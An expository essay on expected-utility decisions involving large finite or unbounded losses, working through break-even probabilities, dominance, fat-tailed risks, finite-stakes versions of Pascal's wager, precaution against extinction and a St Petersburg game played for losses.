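# Expected-utility reasoning when losses are finite but have no upper limit

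## Expected utility, dominance and the cost of two kinds of error

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between acts whose outcomes are uncertain. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

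Some decisions offer an ordinary gain together with a chance of disaster, where the loss would be finite but has no agreed upper limit. Physicists faced roughly this choice before the first test of an atomic bomb. People have since argued over similar choices about particle colliders, climate change, mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) and advanced AI. The same structure appears in philosophical thought experiments, the oldest of which is Pascal's wager. In all of these cases the answer depends on how the probability of the loss trades off against its size, which a very small table can show.

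### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options, states are facts outside the agent's control that affect the result, and an outcome is what the agent ends up with, given one act and one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker should leave it.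 The calculation therefore needs a measure of how much worse one outcome is than another as well as a ranking from best to worst, and when one outcome is a catastrophe, that measure is often what is in dispute.

Two acts and two states are enough to describe the decisions at issue here. Someone can go ahead with a project or hold back, and the project is either safe or dangerous.

| | Safe (probability 1 − p) | Dangerous (probability p) |
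|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | gain of b | loss of L |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are a convention, since only the difference between the two acts within each state affects the choice. So b is how much better it is to go ahead if the project is safe, and L is how much worse it is to go ahead if the project is dangerous. A disaster that would happen whichever act the agent chose doesn't affect the choice. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) made this point about asteroids in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, arguing that even the worst impacts have no bearing on policy if no policy could prevent them.

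An agent can make two mistakes. It can go ahead with a dangerous project and lose L, or hold back from a safe one and forgo the gain b. The choice has asymmetric stakes when one of these mistakes is far worse than the other.

### The break-even probability

Holding back has an expected utility of 0. The expected utility of going ahead is

(1 − p) × b − p × L.

Going ahead is the better act when this is above zero, which means when (1 − p)b is greater than pL. Moving the terms in p to one side gives b > p(b + L), and so the rule is to go ahead only if

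p < b/(b + L).

The quantity on the right is the break-even probability, at which the two acts have equal expected utility. If the gain is 1, the break-even probability is 1/100 for a loss of 99 and 1/1,000,000 for a loss of 999,999.

For any fixed probability p of disaster above zero, a large enough finite loss makes holding back the better act. The loss L has to be greater than b(1 − p)/p, where b is the gain if disaster doesn't happen. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion and the gain is 1, a loss of a billion is enough. But for any fixed loss, the choice still depends on the probability. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 999,999, going ahead has an expected utility of +0.5 if the probability of disaster is one in two million, and −1 if it is one in 500,000.

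If the size of the loss L is not fixed, the formula cannot settle the choice, because no probability above zero is below b/(b + L) for every L. It can be applied only once someone caps the loss or states how likely each size of loss is. A cap can come from a fact about the world, an assumption, or the shape of the utility function.

Doctors have long used the same formula under another name. The threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out and amends, specifies how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. If B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). Treatment is the precaution and disease is the dangerous state, so H corresponds to b and B to L, and the threshold equals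 b/(b + L). The formula agrees with an example in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, where a treatment threshold of 5%, or 1/(1 + 19), corresponds to a missed disease being 19 times worse than a needless treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which kills quickly and which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

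The formula assumes that the probability and the utilities are independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues showed that this assumption fails when the harm to be prevented also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the same event then affects both the probability and the utility. Someone assessing a hazardous project can make a similar mistake by taking L from a damage estimate already reduced to reflect its low probability and then multiplying it by p, which counts the probability twice.

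### How much evidence of safety to ask for

Few people who approve a project write down p. More often somebody has to decide whether to accept that the project is safe, and how much evidence to ask for first depends on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on the seriousness of a mistake. In his example, the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient calls for much more confidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable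 chain reaction would occur, and whether they had framed the problem that way at all. Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

Under the break-even formula, going ahead makes sense only if the probability that the project is safe is above L/(b + L). With a gain b of 1 and a loss L of 99, that threshold is 99%. With a loss of 999,999 it is 99.9999%, and evidence that strong is very hard to get. If an activity has run a thousand times without an accident, that is strong evidence against an accident rate of one in a hundred, because at that rate the chance of a thousand clean runs is only about 1 in 23,000. But if the true rate were one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of a thousand clean runs would still be 99%, so the record is almost no help in distinguishing that rate from an acceptable one.

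Statistical tests involve the same choice. A test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook of the day whose author admitted that the customary levels rest on practice and have no rigid theoretical justification. For a given amount of data, making one kind of error rarer makes the other more common. When the hypothesis under test is that something is harmless, a stricter level therefore produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, which is the opposite of what is needed when L is large.

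Critics of Rudner's argument reply that a scientist need not accept any hypothesis, but can report its probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p amounts to accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting it also requires a value judgment. Richard Jeffrey denied in 1956 that assigning a probability means accepting a further hypothesis about it. The dispute concerns the ideal of value-free science that Hoyningen-Huene (2023) described in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*. This ideal keeps non-scientific values out of the assessment of evidence but lets them guide the choice of topics.

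Jeffrey's division of labour works well enough for the decision table in principle. A physicist can supply p, a public body can supply b and L, and nobody has to declare the project safe. In practice, the estimate of p already contains judgments of Rudner's kind, for example when a pathologist must classify a borderline tissue sample as cancerous or not. Either way, a large L only raises the standard of proof and is not evidence that the danger is real. Someone who raises the estimate of p because the outcome would be horrible counts its severity twice, in both p and L.

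### Dominance, and where it stops

Sometimes an agent can choose without any probabilities. One act statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose the project will go ahead and the remaining question is whether to add a safeguard, which costs c and prevents the loss if the project turns out to be dangerous.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
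|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | b | −L |
| **Safeguard** | b − c | −c |

If the safeguard is free, c is 0. The two rows are then equal in the safe state and the safeguard is better in the dangerous one, so it dominates. This conclusion does not depend on the probability p or the loss L, which makes dominance attractive when the worst case has no known size.

If the safeguard has any cost when the project is safe, adding it no longer dominates leaving it out. Adding it is worse if the project is safe and better if it is not, so the agent has to weigh the two outcomes. Under expected utility, the safeguard is worth adding when the probability of danger p times the loss L is greater than the cost c. With a loss of a million and a cost of 1, it is worth adding if the probability of danger is above one in a million. With a cost of 0.01, the threshold falls to one in a hundred million. Low-cost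 safeguards can therefore be worth adding even when danger is very unlikely, but someone who argues that a precaution costs "almost nothing" is making an expected-utility argument and still has to estimate p and L.

In the original table, neither act dominates the other, because going ahead is worse in the dangerous state and holding back is worse in the safe one, where it gives up b. An agent who looked only at the worst outcome of each act (the maximin rule) would hold back however small p was, but that rule does not follow from dominance.

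Dominance reasoning also requires that the choice of act not change how likely the states are. A free safeguard might halve the loss but make the operators so careless that the chance of danger triples. Within each state, having the safeguard is at least as good as not having it. But its expected loss is 3p × L/2, or 1.5pL, compared with pL without it. The mistake is to treat "dangerous" as a state outside the agent's control when the act affects its probability.

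Newcomb's problem is a famous hard case for dominance reasoning. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes dominates, since it yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. But with probabilities conditional on the act, and dollars standing in for utility, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both only $101,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed one. Evidential decision theorists go by the conditional probabilities and take only the closed box. Both schools would refuse to apply dominance in the example of the careless operators, because there the safeguard does cause the danger.

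### Three meanings of "unbounded"

An "unbounded" loss can mean a single loss of unknown size, a range of finite losses with no upper limit, or an infinite loss. Expected utility theory treats these very differently.

The mildest case is a single loss of unknown size, where the agent replaces L in the formula with its expected value. If the loss would be 1,000 with 90% probability and 1,000,000 with 10% probability, its expected value is 100,900, and with a gain of 1 the break-even probability is about one in 100,000. About 99% of that expected value comes from the possible loss of 1,000,000. Someone who used the most likely size, 1,000, would set the threshold about a hundred times too high.

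Losses are unbounded, in the strict sense, when every possible loss is finite but a larger one is always possible. The expected loss can still be finite if the probabilities shrink fast enough as the losses grow. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected loss is then 2. If the losses double at each step instead of rising by 1, and the probabilities stay the same, the expected loss is no longer finite. This is the St Petersburg game with losses in place of winnings.

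An infinite loss is a single outcome with infinite disutility, such as damnation in some versions of Pascal's wager. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of the outcome is as bad as an even chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility" (2022) treats infinite outcomes and finite but unlimited ones as two distinct sources of a single challenge to the theory. Standard utilities are real numbers, and no real number is infinite. An infinite loss also violates continuity, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory in 1944. Continuity requires that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. If the third is infinitely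 bad, no such gamble exists, because any chance of it, however small, makes the gamble worse than the second. Accepting infinite losses therefore requires giving up or extending the ordinary theory, while accepting only very large finite ones does not.

### Thin and fat tails

Whether losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink depends on the tail of the probability distribution, the part that covers extreme values. Here, a distribution has a fat tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Nordhaus noted that no definition is generally accepted, and *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of environmental economics, reserved the term for tails that shrink like a power of the size, as in the Pareto distribution. The survey compared a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a Pareto distribution whose shape parameter is 3. The first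 row below has its figures, and the others follow from the formulas for the same two curves.

| Chance of a value this far above the mean | Normal | Pareto, shape 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% (1 in 740) | 1.5% (1 in 69) |
| 6 standard deviations | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 300 |
| 10 standard deviations | about 1 in 10²³ | about 1 in 1,050 |

The curves differ by a factor of about ten at three standard deviations. At ten standard deviations, an event that is almost impossible under the normal curve is expected once in a thousand draws under the other.

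Records give a rough way to tell thin tails from fat ones. The tallest person alive is never twice as tall as the second tallest. But Hurricane Katrina cost $91 billion in 2005 (in 2011 dollars), more than twice the $41.5 billion cost of Andrew, until then the costliest American hurricane, according to RFF's *Fat-Tailed Distributions*. A single phenomenon can have both kinds of tail, depending on what one measures. Conte and Kelly pointed out that the most intense hurricane on record, Patricia in 2015, beat the previous record for low central pressure by only 1.1%, so intensity looks thin-tailed even though damage is not. The normal curve they fitted to hurricane damages put only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 storms through 2017 had exceeded that.

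A fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. The Pareto distribution in the table, if its smallest value is 1, has a mean of 1.5. The result depends on how fat the tail is and how steeply disutility rises with damage, as Nordhaus also concluded. If disutility is the square of the damage, the expected disutility under that distribution is 3. If disutility is the cube, the expected disutility is infinite. In practice some upper bound on damage must exist, as Conte and Kelly observed, and researchers sometimes impose one. This makes the expected disutility finite, but its value then depends on where the bound is set. With the cube, cutting the distribution off at a damage of 1,000 gives an expected disutility of about 21, and cutting it off at a million gives about 41. Every higher bound raises the figure further, even though only one draw in a billion exceeds 1,000.

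## Pascal's wager with finite stakes

Pascal's wager is an argument for trying to believe in God, based on what a person stands to gain or lose by believing rather than on evidence that God exists. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, wrote it in notes for his unfinished *Pensées*. The philosopher Ian Hacking called it the first well-understood contribution to decision theory.

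Pascal's wager has the same structure as the choice between going ahead with a project and holding back. A religious life is the precaution, the pleasures it rules out are the gain b from going ahead, and the loss of salvation is the loss L. Pascal made L infinite. Much of the later debate concerns how an infinite loss affects the argument, and how much of the argument still holds if L is very large but finite.

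Pascal accepted that many people cannot simply decide to believe, so he advised them to wager for God by going to mass, taking holy water and acting as believers do until belief came.

### Four arguments in one fragment

In a 1972 paper, Hacking found three arguments in Pascal's notes. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, keeps these three and adds a fourth. He reads two of the four as dominance arguments, which compare outcomes without using probabilities, and two as expected-utility calculations. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, instead count three of the four as dominance arguments.

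Pascal began by saying that reason cannot decide whether God exists, and that someone who wagers on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if not. Hájek, following the philosopher Edward McClennen, sets this out as a table.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | everything is gained | no change |
| **Wager against God** | misery | no change |

One act superdominates another if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best result, and the first act does better in at least one state. Here the worst result of wagering is no change, which is also the best result of not wagering, so wagering superdominates. Only the order of the outcomes matters, so the reward need not be infinite or even large.

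One act superdominates another if every result of the first is at least as good as every result of the second. This is a stronger condition than statewise dominance, which compares the acts one state at a time. A superdominant act cannot have the lower expected utility, even when the choice of act changes how likely the states are. A statewise dominant act can have the lower expected utility in such cases, as with the operators who become careless once they have a safeguard.

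The argument still needs the assumption that a person gives God's existence a probability above zero. An atheist who gives it a probability of zero expects wagering to make no difference, and so has no reason to do it. Hájek also doubts that superdominance is strong enough to oblige anyone else to wager. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, he argued in 2012 that no version of it does.

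Pascal has an imaginary opponent object, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, and if God does not exist, the believer has given these up for nothing. Let c be this loss, and let G be how much better wagering is than not wagering if God exists.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | G | −c |
| **Wager against God** | 0 | 0 |

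The worst result of wagering is now −c, which is below the best result of not wagering, so superdominance fails however small c is. Statewise dominance also fails, because wagering is the worse act if God does not exist. Wagering has the higher expected utility only if p, the probability that God exists, is greater than c/(c + G). This is the earlier break-even probability with c in place of b and G in place of L.

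At the end of the fragment, Pascal denied that the believer loses anything by wagering. He wrote that the believer will be faithful, humble, grateful and generous, and will gain in this life as well as the next. If that is right, the worst result of wagering is strictly better than the best result of not wagering. Hájek calls this "superduperdominance", and it gives even someone who thinks God impossible a reason to wager. But the argument relies on a claim about how religion affects earthly life, which a person who would be miserable as a monk can reasonably reject.

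Pascal's other reply to the opponent was a calculation. Suppose that God is as likely to exist as not and that wagering costs one life. If the prize were two lives, the gamble would be fair. If it were three, a half chance of winning would be worth one and a half lives, which is more than the stake, so a person who had to choose ought to play. Eternal life is a much bigger prize. Hacking called the assumption of even odds "a monstrous premiss", and Hájek points out that ignorance does not justify it in general. For example, a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning may be one in a million.

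The even odds turn out not to matter if the prize is infinite. For any probability p above zero, the expected utility of wagering is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞,

while the expected utility of not wagering is finite. This is the argument that philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager". It has three premises: that the table is right, that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability, and that a rational person maximises expected utility. The cost of piety drops out because a finite cost makes no difference to an infinite sum.

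### Why an infinite reward proves too much

Many critics who rejected Pascal's premises still accepted that his conclusion followed from them. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argued that it does not, developing an objection that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff had raised in the 1980s. Suppose that someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

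½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞,

which is the same as for wagering outright. Rolling a die and wagering only on a six gives the same result, and so does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies.

Almost anything a person does resembles a mixed strategy. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. Even a determined effort to avoid belief might fail. All of these acts have the same infinite expected utility, so maximising expected utility gives no reason to choose wagering over the hamburger.

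Ordinary expected utility assigns the same infinite value to a 90% chance of salvation and a 10% chance. George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite prize. It is hard to deny that the 90% chance is better, but Schlesinger's rule is an extra premise that Pascal did not state and that does not follow from ordinary expected utility.

Bradley Monton tried to defend the wager without an extra premise. He argued that a person who tosses the coin and gets tails is back where she started, so she has the same reason to toss again and will almost certainly get heads eventually. Robertson replied with a plan that uses a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on. The probability of rolling the winning face falls so quickly that the chance of ever rolling it is only one half.

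Someone who rejects Pascal's premises but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Pascal's decision table is correct must still multiply that chance by infinity. Every act then has infinite expected utility for the doubter too, a result that Hájek calls "Pascal's Revenge".

### Rival gods

The table has one column for God's existence, and Pascal had the Catholic God in mind. Denis Diderot raised the many-gods objection in 1746, writing that an imam could reason in the same way. J. L. Mackie later added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin to the list of groups that might win the wager. James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more gods by supposing, for each real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else. If reason cannot decide between religious hypotheses, Pascal's argument supports wagering on each of them, including ones that exclude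 each other.

The difficulty is worse if some gods punish the followers of others. If one god offers a worshipper infinite bliss and a rival threatens the same worshipper with infinite torment, the expected utility of worship is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Ordinary decision theory then gives no ranking, whereas it gave a tie in the hamburger case.

Most defenders reply that the gods are not equally probable. Jeff Jordan would dismiss those with no tradition behind them, and William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the alternatives. James Franklin argued that Catholicism and atheism were the only serious options for Pascal's intended readers, the worldly Parisians of 1660. Paul Saka answered that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism. These defenses all compare probabilities, but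 an infinite reward was supposed to make the exact probabilities irrelevant.

### Putting a finite number in the table

In "Pascal's Wager and Finite Decision Theory" (1994), McClennen questioned whether infinite utilities make sense. One of his worries was that the wager's premises conflict, because infinite utilities violate continuity, an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. According to *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011), McClennen's point is that the theorem then seems to count against maximising expected utility. Someone who assigns infinite utility to an outcome therefore loses the usual reason for following that rule.

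This conflict disappears when the reward is finite. Suppose a person who wagers gains a reward G of 999,999 if God exists and loses 1 through piety if God does not. If the person gives God's existence a probability of one in a thousand, the expected utility of wagering is 0.001 × 999,999 − 0.999 × 1 = 999. A mixed strategy is worth that amount multiplied by the chance that it ends in wagering.

| Act | Chance of ending up wagering | Infinite reward | Reward of 999,999 |
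|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | ∞ | 999 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | ∞ | 499.5 |
| Roll a die and wager on a six | 1/6 | ∞ | 166.5 |
| Go for a hamburger | 1/10,000, say | ∞ | about 0.1 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The acts now come out in a sensible order, with no need for a rule to break ties.

Finite stakes also allow rival gods to be weighed against each other. Suppose that a jealous god, if he exists, will inflict a loss of about a million on anyone who worships Pascal's God. This punishment is an opposite catastrophe, a comparably large loss that the precaution itself might cause. If the jealous god has a probability of one in two thousand, the value of wagering falls from 999 to about 499, which still makes it worthwhile. If both gods have a probability of one in a thousand, the reward and the punishment cancel out, and the burden of piety makes wagering not worthwhile.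 The calculation requires some reason to think one god more probable than the other, but a modest difference is enough when the stakes are this large.

However, the conclusion no longer holds for every positive probability that God exists. The break-even probability in this example is one in a million. At a probability of one in two million, wagering for God has an expected utility of −0.5, tossing the coin −0.25, and wagering against God 0, so wagering against God is best. A larger finite reward lowers the break-even probability, but not to zero.

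Hájek argued that a finite reward can still persuade everyone who gives God a positive (and not infinitesimal) probability. Only finitely many people will ever live, so one of their probabilities is the lowest, and a reward big enough to persuade the person who holds it is big enough for all the others. If the lowest probability is one in a trillion and being pious means giving up 1 unit of utility, the reward has to be worth about a trillion units. The mathematics works, but the size of the reward depends on how sceptical the audience is, and a defender of the wager still has to explain why anyone should believe that salvation is worth that much. Other defenders of finite versions address a smaller audience. Michael Rota, for example, argues that people should wager on Christianity if they think it at least 50% likely.

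A finite reward also fits badly with Pascal's theology. He thought that nothing could be better than salvation and that adding one to infinity leaves it unchanged, but adding one to a finite reward improves it. Some philosophers have tried to keep an infinite reward by using richer number systems. Hájek tried the surreal numbers in 2003, and Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2020) later built them into a general decision theory. Half of an infinite surreal number is smaller than the whole, so the coin toss ranks below outright wagering, but adding one to the number also makes it larger. Hájek concluded that defenders face a dilemma. If chances can reduce the value of salvation, additions can increase it, and then salvation is not the best possible thing. If neither can change it, eating the hamburger is as good as wagering. Jackson and Andrew Rogers are willing to give up the claim that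 salvation is the best possible thing, since they find it much less plausible than the claim that a 90% chance of salvation is better than a 10% chance.

### Precaution against human extinction

Arguments about technology sometimes use infinite losses in the same way. Anthony Kenny suggested in 1985 that nuclear Armageddon has infinite disutility. In the 1970s, a campaigner against recombinant DNA research called for a total ban if there was "even the smallest possibility" of creating a bacterium that humans could not resist. People have also compared AI risk to the wager, although *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* objects that a 10% chance of extinction is an ordinary probability.

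Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early draft for a Cambridge workshop, argued that precaution against catastrophes makes sense because the losses are finite. He was defending the economist Martin Weitzman's theorem about climate catastrophe, which some readers had taken to involve infinite losses. If the losses were infinite, Rendall pointed out, the theorem would be as useless for guiding action as Pascal's table. If the United States burned as much fossil fuel as it could, it might cause runaway warming, but it might also provoke a backlash that put a Green government in power. Cutting emissions might prevent the warming, or it might conceivably lead to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. With infinite stakes, both policies have infinite expected utility and infinite expected disutility, however unlikely these outcomes are.

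Human extinction would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but Rendall takes it to be a finite loss, so its probability under each policy matters. Higher and lower emissions might both lead to permanent impoverishment, but higher emissions are much more likely to, so there is still a case for cutting them. The same reasoning applies to the choice between two gods of unequal probability.

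Rendall also used finite stakes to explain why people should sometimes act on a theory they think is probably false. In one of his examples, a doctor can treat a patient's acne either with a drug that relieves it or with one that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably give the better result, but the doctor should obviously prescribe the first.

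His main example, which he adapted from Weitzman, is about fire insurance. A householder can pay $200 a year for a policy that she would value at $500,000 if her house burned down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. She thinks it 60% likely that the first adviser is right and 40% likely that the second is. (The draft's wording gives both advisers odds of one in a thousand, but this is a misprint, since the calculation uses 1 in 10,000 for the first.)

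| | Chance of fire | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser (60% credence) | 1 in 10,000 | $50 |
| Second adviser (40% credence) | 1 in 1,000 | $500 |
| Both, weighted by credence | 4.6 in 10,000 | $230 |

If she followed only the adviser she found more credible, she would decline the policy, because $50 is less than the $200 premium. Weighting both opinions gives 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230, which is more than the premium, so she should insure. Rendall gets $229.91 because he subtracts the premium from the payout before multiplying, but he reaches the same conclusion.

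The result depends on her credences and the premium. The expected payout equals the premium when her credence in the second adviser is one third, and she should decline the policy if her credence is lower. At a premium of $250, she should decline it even with her present credences. But if a fire were an infinite loss, she should pay any finite premium as long as she had any doubt about the first adviser.

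Insuring against a global catastrophe is harder than insuring a house against fire. A climate policy or a ban on research can create dangers of its own, which fire insurance does not, and the calculation should include them. A householder can also use the many records of house fires to judge between her advisers, but there are no such records of human extinction.

Rendall presented his argument as a new justification for a rule proposed by the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that modern technology has made it possible for people to destroy humanity. He therefore wanted decision-makers "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", even when the grounds for hope are as good as the grounds for fear. But he required the possibility of disaster to be well grounded, and excluded "mere fearful fantasies".

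Jonas thought that gambling with humanity's existence risks a potentially infinite loss for a finite gain. Rendall's version of the argument needs only a very large finite loss. He suggests treating the rule against such gambles as a general policy, because nobody can do a full cost-benefit analysis every time such a risk comes up, and people who tried might talk themselves into taking it lightly. But a policy of ruling out such gambles ignores how small the probability of catastrophe is, as maximin does. It also gives no guidance when both options carry some risk of catastrophe, unless somebody compares the two probabilities.

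The rule's scope is another problem. Jonas also forbade any risk to "the essence of man" and counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, so following the rule strictly might mean giving up a great deal. Nordhaus warned that attaching infinite disutility to such risks could justify preventive wars against barely visible shifts of power in the distant future. Rendall answered that the rule should cover only a few truly apocalyptic dangers, such as climate change and thermonuclear war. He argued that climate change has a well-understood mechanism and that good evidence shows one course of action is more dangerous than the other. Most other choices give us no more reason to fear acting than to fear holding back.

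Rendall admitted that this does not resolve every odd case. In an example adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster, television signals attract visitors from space, who might save the Earth or destroy it. The two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. Suppose that extinction is a loss of a quadrillion, and that broadcasting raises its probability by one in a trillion. The expected loss is then 1,000, which could easily outweigh the pleasure of watching television, even if the one-in-a-trillion figure is only a hunch. Rendall would not dismiss this conclusion. He suggested that it may seem absurd only because people are used to television. He thought that if technology has made such dangers common, extreme caution would be the reasonable response.

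## The St Petersburg game played for losses

Putting a finite reward in Pascal's table gave the acts a sensible order again. This remedy works for a single finite stake but can fail when there are infinitely many possible stakes, each finite and larger than the last, as in the St Petersburg game, a coin game mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century.

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, and so on. Each possible win adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite price to play, yet half of all players win only $2, and three quarters win no more than $4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of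 Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the game looks like a counterexample to the rule of maximising expected value, though it is not strictly a paradox because no contradiction follows. Hacking thought that few people would pay even $25 to play, and according to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many commentators agree with him.

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem, and Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in the proceedings of the St Petersburg Academy in 1738. Daniel argued that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and he took the utility of money to be its logarithm. For a player with no other money, the game is then worth the same as a guaranteed $4. But the logarithm reduces only prizes paid in money, so it doesn't help if the game pays 2ⁿ units of utility. It doesn't help with losses of money either, since on Daniel's view each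 dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

### Finite losses with an infinite expectation

Now suppose that the player loses 2ⁿ units of utility instead of winning 2ⁿ dollars. The expected loss is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

No single outcome is infinite. The coin lands heads sooner or later with probability 1, and the player then loses a definite amount.

Expected utility seems to recommend paying any fee to escape the game, however high. For example, the 1,001 smallest possible losses together contribute 1,001 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is greater than a fee of 1,000. The same argument works for any larger fee. Yet a fee of 1,000 looks excessive, because the player would lose more than that only if the first nine tosses were all tails, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

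This game raises the same difficulties as Pascal's infinite stakes. If going ahead with a project carries any chance of having to play the game, the project's expected loss is infinite and the break-even probability is zero. A 10% chance of having to play is therefore no better than a 90% chance. Even a tiny chance of playing is worse than any fixed loss, so the game violates continuity, although none of its individual losses does.

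The expected loss in the reversed game is infinite because the probability of a large loss falls too slowly as the loss grows. Doubling the size of a loss only halves the chance of losing at least that much. Under a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 3, which has a finite mean, doubling the loss divides that chance by eight.

### Two conflicts with dominance

The reversed game is worse than every one of its possible outcomes. This cannot happen when the expected loss is finite, because at least one outcome must then be as bad as the average or worse.

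Suppose an agent must play one of two copies of the game, A and B, each with its own coin. The copies give the same probabilities of the same losses, so they should be equally bad. If A's coin first lands heads on the third toss, the loss from A is 8. B still has an infinite expected loss, so the agent would rather keep the loss of 8 than play B. She would also rather keep a loss of 1,048,576, or any other loss A could produce. She therefore knows in advance that she will prefer A's result, whatever it is, to playing B, so it seems that she should already prefer A to B. But the same argument with A and B swapped implies that she should prefer B to A.

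Adding a one-unit penalty to every loss in A makes the conflict sharper. A's possible losses are then 3, 5, 9 and so on. Each is still finite, so the agent would still keep A's result and refuse B. Yet A is now plainly a worse game than B, whose losses are 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same probabilities.

The argument compares each known result of A with B as a gamble. This is not ordinary statewise dominance, because B is the better choice in some states, such as when A loses 8 and B loses 2. Comparing known results with a gamble leads to no contradiction when expected losses are finite. An agent could avoid the contradiction by refusing to make this comparison when there are infinitely many possible results, by no longer ranking the game below every finite loss, or by adopting a utility function with a lower bound, so that losses cannot keep doubling.

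Dominance can also give a clear answer where expected utility gives none. Suppose the game becomes one unit better in every state, so that the losses are 1, 3, 7 and so on. The improved game statewise dominates the original and is obviously preferable. But its expected loss is 1/2 + 3/4 + 7/8 + …, which is also infinite, so expected utility does not rank it above the original. The same would be true if every outcome improved by a million units.

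### What a cap does

If the loss is capped, the expected loss is finite. Suppose the losses stop growing at 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion, so the player loses this amount if the first head comes on toss 47 or later. Each of the first 47 tosses contributes 1 to the expected loss. The first head comes after toss 47 with probability 1/2⁴⁷, which contributes 1 more, for a total of 48. In general, a cap of 2ᴺ gives an expected loss of N + 1, so doubling the cap adds only one unit.

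If the losses are 3ⁿ instead, toss n contributes 3ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ to the expected loss, and the contributions grow with n. With a cap of 3ᴺ, the expected loss is 4 × 1.5ᴺ − 3.

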